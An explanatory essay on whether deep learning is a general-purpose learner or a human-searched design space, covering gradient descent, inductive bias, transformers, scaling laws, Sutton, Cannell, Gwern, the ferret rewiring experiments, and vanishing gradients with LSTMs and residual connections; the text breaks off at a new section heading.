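# Deep learning: a general-purpose learner, or a space of models that needs human design

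## What people choose and what the machine learns

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a many-layered mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Chatbots, speech recognisers and programs that label photographs all use it. Before deep learning became common, engineers had to write code that extracted useful features from the raw data, such as the edges in a photograph, and a learning algorithm was then applied to those features. In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that the newer systems learn these features from data with "a general-purpose learning procedure".

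Researchers disagree about how general-purpose deep learning is. Some see it as one method that learns whatever people can collect data for. Others see it as an enormous family of possible models, most of them bad, in which people have had to search for the good ones. A third group agrees that the search is necessary but expects machines to do it. All three groups are describing the same systems, so it helps to know which parts a machine learns and which parts a person chose beforehand.

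### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A network is a chain of simple functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

Each link in the chain is a layer. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. One popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear step, a chain of any length would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The multipliers in these sums are the weights. LeCun and colleagues compare them to knobs and say that a typical system in 2015 had up to hundreds of millions of them. Large systems now regularly have hundreds of billions, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

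Training needs a score. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the desired ones. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and then repeats:

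θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that a person picks.

Suppose a network is f(x) = wx, with one weight, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6, so the right weight is 3. Let the loss be half the squared error, and let the weight start at 1. The output is then 2, so the error is −4 and the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8 and then to 2.28, and each step covers 40% of the remaining distance. With a learning rate of 0.6, the weight moves to 5.8 and then to −0.92, overshooting 3 by more at each step. The two runs use the same network and data and differ only in the learning rate, which a person chose.

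Training a real network requires the gradient for billions of weights at once, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. Practitioners rarely use the whole dataset for each step. In stochastic gradient descent, they estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, take a step and draw another batch. After training, they measure the network on a test set of examples it was not trained on. LeCun and colleagues report that with large networks this simple training procedure rarely gets stuck at poor settings of the weights, although many researchers in the late 1990s thought it would.

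### What gradient descent leaves to people

Gradient descent sets the weights, and people set everything else, or at least the rules for setting it. They choose the architecture, which is the fixed plan of which operations the network applies, in what order, and which weights the operations share. They also choose the training recipe, which includes the data, the loss, the optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights), the initial weights, the learning rate and the size of the model.

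Small design decisions can have large effects. Early deep networks used a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, and researchers had to train them layer by layer before training the whole network. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) call it "an unexpected and pleasant surprise" that ReLU removed the need for this step. Nobody had derived this result from a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic that such a theory is coming, concede that practitioners still use methods "discovered largely through trial and error".

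### Why a learner needs a preference

Training examples alone do not determine what a network should predict for an input it has not seen. For example, the rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) exactly. At x = 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. The three points do not favor either rule, so a learner that makes a prediction must have a preference that does not come from them.

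A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025), following the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, defines it formally as a minimal set of assumptions that, combined with the training data and any new input, logically imply the learner's prediction for that input. By this definition, a learner with no inductive bias could not make predictions for new inputs.

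Architecture is one place where people put such assumptions, and the benefit is easy to measure in image recognition. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the first layer turns it into 16 feature maps of the same size, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each location. The layer then has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 outputs. A fully connected layer links every input to every output, so it needs 3,072 × 16,384 = 50,331,648 weights, leaving out biases (the constants that many layers add to each sum).

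A convolutional layer does the same job with two restrictions. First, each output sees only a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, which is 27 numbers. This alone would reduce the number of weights to 442,368. Second, all 1,024 locations in a feature map share the same 27 weights. That leaves 27 × 16 = 432 weights, less than 1/100,000 of the number in the fully connected layer.

The saving depends on two assumptions about images. Restricting each output to a small patch makes sense if nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Sharing the weights makes sense if a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting anywhere else. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, call these assumptions locality and translation invariance, and argue that both are roughly true of photographs. If someone shuffled the pixels of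 every image in the same fixed order, a fully connected network would learn just as well, since it never used the layout, but the convolutional network would lose most of its advantage.

The fully connected layer can compute anything the convolution can if most of its 50 million weights are zero and the rest repeat in the right pattern. But nothing in particular steers gradient descent toward that arrangement, so restricting the layer to a convolution can improve learning even though it reduces what the layer can compute.

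People can often put the same assumption into the data instead of the architecture. An engineer who wants a network to recognise a cat anywhere in the frame may use convolutions or add shifted copies of the training images. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, follow an essay by Welling in describing built-in structure as "training data in disguise". They add that even a good bias may help less when the dataset is very large, and that flaws in a bias are most apparent with such datasets. Much of the dispute is about how much the benefit of a good bias shrinks as the dataset grows.

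### The transformer

Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It handles a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), each represented by a vector (a list of numbers). Its central operation, attention, lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others.

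From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other's value flows in. For all tokens at once,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_k ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the values. The division by √d_k stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls.

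Several such operations, or heads, run in parallel with different matrices. A small fully connected network then processes each position separately, and this arrangement repeats in a stack of layers.

Attention assumes less about distance than a convolution does, because it connects any two positions in one step. It still has a bias, since it applies the same matrices at every position, and reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. Word order matters in language, so Vaswani and colleagues added a signal for position. They used fixed sine and cosine waves, then tried letting the network learn the signal, and got nearly identical results. The network could therefore learn something that people had designed by hand, but a person still decided to let it.

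Their base model for translating English into German shows how much surrounds the learned part.

| Part of the system | In the base model | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of the weight matrices | about 3.1 million in each encoder layer | gradient descent |
| Operations and their order | attention with 8 heads, then a small fully connected network | people (architecture) |
| Shared weights | the same matrices at every position | people (architecture) |
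| Size | vectors of 512 numbers; 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | people (recipe) |
| Data | about 4.5 million sentence pairs | people (recipe) |
| Optimiser | Adam, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients | people (recipe) |
| Learning rate | climbs for 4,000 steps to about 0.0007, then falls with the square root of the step number | people (recipe) |
| Guard against overfitting | dropout, which zeroes a random 10% of certain values during training | people (recipe) |

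The encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation. Each encoder layer uses the same 3.1 million weights for a sentence of any length. A single fully connected layer between two sequences of 100 512-dimensional vectors would need about 2.6 billion weights and would work only for that length. The values in the table came from repeated experiments. A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" credits one author, Niki Parmar, with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants".

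### What more compute buys

Once people have settled on a design, they want to know what a larger budget will get them. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or parameters (the weights and other learned numbers) grow. For compute it usually has the form

L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

C is the amount of arithmetic spent on training. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can get below. For text, researchers often identify it with the unpredictability of language. The constant a sets how far above E the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. L − E plotted against C on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −α.

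*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted the formula without the floor and put the exponent at about 0.054. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separated out the irreducible part of the loss and found that the best model size grew with the compute budget in much the same way for every type of data it covered. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ordinary language models still follow approximate power laws over the range of budgets tested.

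Compute is the only variable in the formula, but the choice of architecture matters too. Simon and colleagues describe the regularity as one that holds within an architectural family, which people have to choose first. They also point out that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture. A better design might lower the curve or steepen it, and the advantage of a steeper curve would grow with the compute budget. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), which explores a variant of attention, cites recent studies in which most proposed techniques shifted the error without changing the exponent.

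### Four meanings of "general-purpose"

People who call deep learning general-purpose may mean that the family of networks can express any function, a claim that universal approximation theorems make precise. This doesn't show that a network can handle new questions, because a large enough lookup table can also reproduce any finite set of answers without being able to answer a new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore distinguishes what a network can represent from whether training finds it and whether the result holds up on new data.

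People who call deep learning "general-purpose" may also mean that one training method works for the whole family of models. Backpropagation works on any stack of reasonably smooth modules, whether they process sound, text or images, so nobody has to invent a new learning algorithm for each. LeCun and colleagues used the phrase in this sense in 2015. People still have to decide which stack to build, because backpropagation can compute gradients for a bad architecture as well as a good one.

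A much stronger claim is that one fixed architecture and recipe learns well in every domain of interest without redesign. Such a system would be a universal learner. Goyal and Bengio write that there is "no completely general-purpose learning algorithm", because any learner that does better on some kinds of data does worse on others. This is compatible with expecting transformers to handle text, images and sound, since the domains people care about may have enough in common for one inductive bias to suit them all.

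Finally, the method might find its own successors, with machines doing the design work that people do now. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes the aim as using computer time in place of researchers' time, but notes that earlier searches had mostly rearranged layers that experts had designed.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Bengio co-wrote both the 2015 description of a "general-purpose learning procedure" and the denial, five years later, that a completely general-purpose algorithm exists. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns the training method and the second concerns a universal learner. The 2015 review also reports that convolutional networks were much easier to train and generalised much better than fully connected ones, which supports the case for design. Machines could also learn to design learners even if no universal learner exists, by producing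 a different architecture for each domain. One side points out that the same algorithm trains everything, and the other replies that somebody had to invent the convolution and the transformer, but both can be right, so neither has yet answered the other.

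## The case that deep learning is a universal learner

People who think deep learning is close to a universal learner argue mostly from experience. In several fields of AI, simpler programs that used more computation outperformed programs full of expert knowledge. The human brain seems to learn very different skills with tissue that looks much the same throughout. And when engineers made language models larger, the models acquired abilities that nobody had designed into them.

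### Expert knowledge against computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation far outperform methods that rely on human expertise in the long run. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Most researchers in computer chess had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and then programs that combined search with learning overtook theirs. These programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

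Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others did much more computation and used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence (such as the words) from an observed one (the sounds). The statistical methods won, and deep learning later did better still with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that searched images for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features of image patches. Sutton wrote that researchers had discarded all this and that modern networks used "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

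His explanation is that researchers plan as if the compute available to them will stay constant. Suppose the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and some piece of expert knowledge is worth a fourfold increase in compute. A program without that knowledge catches up in four years. After 20 years, a dollar buys 1,024 times as much compute, which is far more than the fourfold gain from the expert knowledge.

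But an engineer could keep the expert knowledge, buy the cheaper computers too, and stay four times ahead. So Sutton must also claim that built-in knowledge gets in the way of scaling. He concedes that the two don't have to conflict but says that they do in practice, because researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach, and because expert knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra compute harder to use. He is generalising from a few fields. Chess and Go support the claim better than vision does, since the winning vision networks kept some of their human design, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a reply.

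The essay also claims less than people sometimes take from it. One of Sutton's main examples, the 1997 chess program, succeeded through search, and learning played little part in it. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and deep learning is only one way to learn. He also doesn't say that a single architecture will suit every domain. He advises building in methods that let a machine make discoveries, rather than the discoveries people have already made.

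### The brain as an example

The brain is the obvious candidate for a universal learner that already exists. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, defines such a machine by what it has before training: a prior over possible models, an initial utility function and a learning algorithm. The utility function scores outcomes, and the algorithm keeps revising the machine's internal program to get outcomes that score higher. Cannell mentions that the idea can be formalised with AIXI, a theoretical agent based on an ideal of prediction called Solomonoff induction, but he considers AIXI useless in practice.

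The prior is how plausible the learner considers each model before seeing any data. In the earlier example, the straight line y = x and a curve both fit the same three points perfectly, so a learner that starts with odds of nine to one in favor of the line will still have those odds after seeing the points. If the next point lies on the curve and off the line, the line is ruled out, however strongly the prior favored it. Enough data can therefore correct a prior, as long as the prior gave the right rule some probability.

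Cannell admits that anyone could "smuggle in" innate skills through the prior, but he expects the prior to be tiny, measured in bits, compared with what the machine goes on to learn. Applied to the brain, this idea becomes the universal learning hypothesis, also known as the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis, which says that the brain learns all its significant mental skills with the same general machinery. The hypothesis grew out of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a simple and fairly uniform structure. Cannell counts as innate only the machinery for learning and reward, an "initial rough architecture" and a small library of simple circuits.

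The rival view is evolved modularity, which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised. It holds that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised programs, for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food and choosing mates, and that learning mostly adjusts these programs.

Cannell argues against evolved modularity partly because genes have little room for innate programs. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits per letter. Cannell puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at about 100 trillion. Even if the whole genome did nothing but specify these connections, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Genes could list every connection in a worm's brain, but in a human brain they can only give rules for growing large regions. The calculation rules out a complete innate wiring diagram, but it leaves open the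 possibility that these rules strongly favor some skills over others.

Cannell also treats the success of deep learning as evidence. By 2015, networks trained with simple algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent led most of the important benchmarks in vision and speech and had learned to play Atari games. The prior in these systems was a short list of settings that fixed the architecture and controlled the training. He concluded that the ideal amount of prior information is "just a little", and that a universal learner becomes a visual system when trained on images and a speech recogniser when trained on speech.

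### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiment behind the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis is from *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000). The researchers operated on newborn ferrets and cut off the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving signals from the eye. The researchers then showed the animals striped patterns at different angles and recorded the auditory cortex's response with optical imaging and electrodes.

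In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to the same angle are grouped in patches. At certain points, patches for all the angles meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex had patches and pinwheels too. Its individual neurons were about as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, with no significant difference in a comparison of 42 cells with 48.

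The map as a whole was cruder than in normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and larger, less regular patches. MIT News quoted Sur as saying that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". The imaging covered only four rewired animals and three normal ones.

A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. After learning to respond differently to light and sound, they responded as they would to light when a light reached them only through the rewired pathway. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although their acuity was lower than with normal vision. Cannell accepts that the rewired cortex worked less well and suggests that the crude surgery may have been the cause.

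The strongest challenge to his reading came later, from Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They accept the recordings and find it striking that the ferrets stopped responding to the light when the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. But noticing a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the animals used the new map. Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input. They point out that the original experimenters had suggested something similar, and conclude that no part of the cortex, at any age, can take on a kind of computation its structure didn't already support.

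This criticism weakens the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis less than it might seem to. If auditory and visual cortex perform similar operations to begin with, they share a design, which is what the hypothesis predicts. But a design shared by sight and hearing could still be specialised. Neighbouring points on the retina tend to carry related signals, as do neighbouring points along the inner ear. An inductive bias for that sort of input would help with both senses but might not help with, say, planning a journey.

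Cannell's other examples have the same limitation, because they all involve one sense standing in for another. He cites blind people who have learned to interpret images delivered as touch on the tongue, and others who navigate by clicking and process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex. When a reader asked whether anyone had seen cortex rewired for a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex receiving sensory input, Cannell only vaguely remembered something like that.

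### The argument over evolved modules

A commenter called V_V argued for evolved modularity in the comments on Cannell's essay. Brains perform the same tasks in the same places across people and even across species. Damage to particular regions can leave lasting and very specific deficits, such as an inability to recognise faces. A newborn horse can walk within hours. And if engineers train an artificial network twice from different random starting weights, its units take on different functions each time, so a general learner ought to produce brains that vary much more than real ones do.

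Cannell replied that location can explain most of the regularity. The region that receives input from the eyes becomes visual, and each function has a best location because long connections are slower and use more energy. People often recover from strokes by relearning what they lost. He attributed the horse's early walking to innate circuits in the brainstem, which his hypothesis allows. He thought the ferret experiments ruled out the idea that each region of cortex contains complex innate circuitry for its own task.

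Another commenter objected that this refutes only an extreme version of evolved modularity, and that a flexible cortex with strong genetic priors would fit the same facts. That seems right. Cannell wrote during the discussion that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learning machine. After that, the two sides were disagreeing about how much the brain relies on learning and how much on genetic priors.

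V_V also doubted that deep learning supports the hypothesis. Deep networks need far more examples than people do, which suggests that people have stronger priors. Deep learning also isn't a single algorithm. It has so many architectures and settings, V_V wrote, that adapting them to a task is a substantial learning problem in itself. Cannell answered that the two kinds of learner are hard to compare, because people bring years of other experience to a new task. He responded to the point about architectures only by suggesting dropping the term "deep learning", and never explained who or what chooses among them. When he described the prior as "just a little", he counted the settings that people ended up with but not those they had tried and rejected.

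A more recent model of the brain gives evolution a larger role while still treating the cortex as uniform. According to an essay in Asterisk, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies reflexes and, more importantly, perhaps hundreds or thousands of training signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns. This would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, even though both have much the same kind of learning tissue.

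According to the essay, the details of the model are far from validated. One piece of evidence for it is a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If Byrnes is right, evolution did a great deal of design work on the brain's equivalent of the loss function. In deep learning the loss is part of the training recipe, so a learner that needs a different elaborate set of signals for every way of life is not a universal learner, even if its architecture never changes.

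### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, thought that GPT-3 came close to showing that a simple artificial network can acquire a broad range of skills, which neither chess programs nor ferrets show. GPT-3 was a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token in text from the internet, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had built in this ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

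According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once people have found an architecture that scales, such as attention or convolution, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Gwern cites Cannell's essay for the comparison with the brain. Gwern attributes a weaker version of the hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which every part of an intelligent system can scale but people still have to invent the parts one by one.

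Gwern argues that predicting text can lead to something like reasoning, because a model could not predict text as well as people do without understanding what they understand. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and at about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits. Gains below 2 bits are small and hard to get. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability needs one more bit than a model that is certain of "she". Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. In Gwern's view, knowledge of names, causes and intentions shows up in tiny improvements like this one.

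Large amounts of data are supposed to push a network towards general rules. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and Gwern guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of these sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. Memorising is therefore easier when there are few examples, but with enough of them the memorised table becomes far too large, and the general method becomes the easier way to lower the loss. If this holds for most skills, data can replace much of the human work of designing a better inductive bias.

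Gwern admits that the argument alone had never persuaded him. Many algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to do it. The necessary text might not exist, or the architecture might stop improving at a mediocre level. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss kept falling roughly as the scaling laws had predicted. The formula that gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 gives about 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times the compute. He wrote that he didn't know which abilities that improvement would bring.

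He goes further than Sutton or Cannell on architecture. He thinks that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. If so, every reasonable design would eventually reach the same results, and the choice of architecture would only affect how much compute that takes. But compute is limited, so if one design needs 1,000 times as much as another, only the more efficient one is usable in practice.

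The forecast about investment has held up well. In 2020, Gwern wondered whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build models 100 times larger, trained first on text, images and video and then on thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes".

### Sutton on language models

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to make language models larger. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said it was an open question whether language models were an example of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since their training text records what people have already worked out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models will have lost out in the same way as chess programs that relied heavily on human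 knowledge.

Patel gave the usual answer from supporters of scaling, that text provides a good starting point and reinforcement learning can take the model on from there. He noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because proving a theorem has a clear goal and doesn't require learning how the physical world responds. He agreed that people could in principle start with human knowledge and scale up later, but said this had always turned out badly in practice. He could only speculate about why.

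That is a thin basis for a prediction. When Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still apply once AI researchers could increase in number as fast as computers do, Sutton called it an observation about one 70-year period that might not hold for the next.

Sutton's remarks on generalisation are a stronger objection to the universal-learner view. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, and that nothing in it favours a solution that will work on new ones. He credited good generalisation in modern networks to the people who tried different things until something worked: "Humans did it." Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems and were writing better-designed code. Sutton answered that if only one solution fits all the training problems, finding it doesn't count as generalising.

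Gwern and Sutton both think that enough varied data can leave a network with only one workable solution. Gwern thinks this is how scale produces general ability. Sutton focuses on the cases where several solutions remain, and he thinks only the researchers' choices explain why a network ends up with a good one. Whether scale can replace design therefore depends on how often the data leave more than one solution. Sutton makes the strong claim that nothing in gradient descent helps a network find a good solution, but he offered no experiment to support it.

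### How much can the view concede?

All the proponents leave something for evolution or engineers to provide.

| Proponent | What is there before learning | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | methods of search and learning; in vision, convolution and certain invariances | knowledge of space, objects and other agents |
| Cannell | learning and reward machinery, a rough architecture, a few simple circuits | all significant mental skills |
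| Gwern | an architecture that scales | sophisticated behaviour |
| Byrnes, as described in Asterisk | a uniform learner, reflexes and many training signals | a model of the world, plans and concepts |

Convolution is an awkward exception for Sutton. He says researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space and symmetry, but convolution builds in locality, which is an idea about space, and translation invariance, which is a symmetry. By his standard, researchers should abandon convolution as they did edge detectors. If they should keep it, then some human discoveries about the world are worth building in, and his lesson becomes advice to build in fewer of them.

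Cannell's defence is that the built-in part is very small. If 30 yes-or-no decisions fix a network's design, the design takes up 30 bits, less than four letters of ordinary text, whereas a billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion. By this measure, nearly all of the network is learned. But 30 such decisions also distinguish more than a billion possible designs. A researcher who picks among them at random will need about two training runs if half of them work well, and about a million if one in a million does, though the design is 30 bits long in either case. Cannell is right that short designs are exponentially easier to find than long ones, but the size of the built-in part doesn't show how many short designs fail.

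A universal learner can be hard to find. The definition rules out redesign for each new domain, but it allows any amount of trial and error beforehand. It also doesn't require one trained network to handle every domain. Patel relayed an observation by the philosopher Toby Ord that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, needed a separately trained agent for each game. That fits the definition if the same recipe produced them all.

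Deep learning can be a universal learner even if people designed the convolution and the transformer, provided that they don't have to design a new architecture for every new kind of data. The spread of transformers from text to images and sound supports this view. If each domain needed its own search for a design, the generality would come from the researchers rather than from deep learning.

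## The case that deep learning is a design space searched by people

Even if one recipe now handles text, images and sound, somebody had to find it. Researchers who consider this the central fact about deep learning describe it as a design space, the set of all architectures and training recipes that count as deep learning, and say that people do the searching. Their argument goes roughly like this:

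1. "Deep learning" names a family of trainable networks, and the members differ greatly.
2. Most members of the family learn badly.
3. People found the useful members through insight and through trial and error.
4. So the generality of deep learning belongs to the family together with the people who search it.
5. So a network can be excellent at its task without being able to find a better network.

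Different writers have made different parts of this case. The facts it starts from are mostly right, but they support its conclusions less firmly than they seem to.

### Programs with adjustable parts

In a Facebook post, *Differentiable Programming*, LeCun (2018) declared that "deep learning" had outlived its usefulness as a buzzword and proposed "differentiable programming" instead. He admitted that this was "little more than a rebranding", but he thought the important point was that people were building a new kind of software by assembling blocks whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers and training the whole assembly from examples. The program can contain loops and conditions, but it has to be differentiable, meaning that the computer can work out how a slight change to each number would affect the result.

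*What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019), from the developers of the machine-learning library Flux, gives the new name a larger meaning. It describes a move in the opposite direction from deep learning, towards simpler models that make more use of a problem's structure. On either account, a person has to supply the structure.

In his lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Teh (2019) says that people "programme" a space of solutions by choosing the architecture and the objective, and that the computer then searches this space by training on data. So there are two searches, one inside the other, and gradient descent performs only the inner one. If the space contains no good solution, or none that training can reach, people have to carry out the outer search by choosing a different space.

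The blogger bonotake (2019), in *origin of differentiable programming*, goes further and calls deep-learning frameworks programming languages. On the design-space view, a trained network's success at a task doesn't show that deep learning itself understands the task, much as accounting software doesn't show that the language it was written in understands accounting. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because gradient descent fills in nearly all of a trained network, whereas programmers write all of an accounting program.

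*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous forum post, offers a rule of thumb that an architecture counts as deep learning if it has at least millions of parameters that start at random values, arranges them in largely uniform layers, and updates them with a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. One commenter preferred a definition so broad that every intelligent system would be a special case. Under a definition that broad, the prediction that deep learning will solve some problem has almost no content, because it leaves open which network will do it and who will design it.

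### How a gradient vanishes

McAllester (2017) says in *Architectures and Universality*, a lecture for a deep learning course, that architectures differ in what they can express, how easily they learn and how much knowledge of their subject they embody. The convolution's assumptions about images are an example of such knowledge. Ease of learning is a separate problem, and it is the best reason to think most deep networks learn badly.

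Backpropagation finds the gradient for an early layer by multiplying together the effects of all the layers after it. Suppose that each of 100 layers takes in one number and puts out one number. Then

∂L/∂x₀ = ∂L/∂x₁₀₀ × s₁₀₀ × s₉₉ × … × s₁

where x₀ is the input to the first layer, x₁₀₀ is the output of the last, and s_k is the slope of layer k, or how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. If every slope is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The error signal reaches the start of the network about 38,000 times weaker than it left the end, so the early layers barely learn. If every slope is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and the early layers make wild jumps.

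A larger learning rate would help the early layers but make the later ones overshoot. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight separately, which solves part of the problem. But a layer in a real network multiplies the signal by a matrix of slopes, and a long product of matrices tends to preserve a few directions and shrink the rest. The signal that reaches the early layers then carries little information, however much the optimiser amplifies it.

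Deeper networks leave less room for error. In a 10-layer chain, the gradient stays within a factor of ten of its original size if the geometric mean of the slopes is between about 0.79 and 1.26. In a 100-layer chain, the mean has to be between about 0.977 and 1.023. An engineer who picked layers without knowing this would nearly always end up outside that range.

This also helps explain the surprising success of ReLU. It replaced the logistic function, the standard S-shaped function, whose slope is at most 0.25. Ten logistic layers with weights of 1 shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of its size. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs.

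### Gates and shortcuts

The problem is especially bad in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at each step. A network that reads 100 words is in effect 100 layers deep. To learn that a verb near the end of a passage depends on a noun near the beginning, it needs an error signal that is still usable after passing back through all the steps between them.

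Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that avoids it, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In its now standard form, it has a memory cell c that changes at each step t according to

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is the new content the network might store. The input gate i_t controls how much of it to add, and the forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory to keep. Both gates are numbers between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the current input and its own previous output, using learned weights.

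Along the direct path from one memory state to the next, the slope is f_t. With a forget gate of 0.999, about 90% of the gradient survives 100 steps, while with a gate of 0.9, 0.00003 of it survives, the same as before. Gradient descent can therefore create a long memory by learning to keep the gate close to 1, though the design doesn't guarantee that it will. The 1997 version had no forget gate and kept the slope at exactly 1. Schmidhuber and two other researchers added the gate a few years later so that the network could clear its memory.

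Residual connections apply a similar idea to networks with many layers. Instead of replacing its input x_k with a new value, a block of layers computes a correction F(x_k) and adds it:

x_{k+1} = x_k + F(x_k)

The slope of the block is then 1 plus the slope of F. Suppose F has a slope of 0.05 in half of 100 blocks and −0.05 in the other half. The whole stack keeps about 88% of the gradient. Without the shortcuts, the product of the slopes would be around 10⁻¹³⁰, which is effectively zero. The corrections have to start small, because slopes of 0.9 in every F would make the gradient explode. Engineers therefore also need suitable initial weights and a way to keep the values inside the network at a stable scale.

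### A deeper network that learned worse

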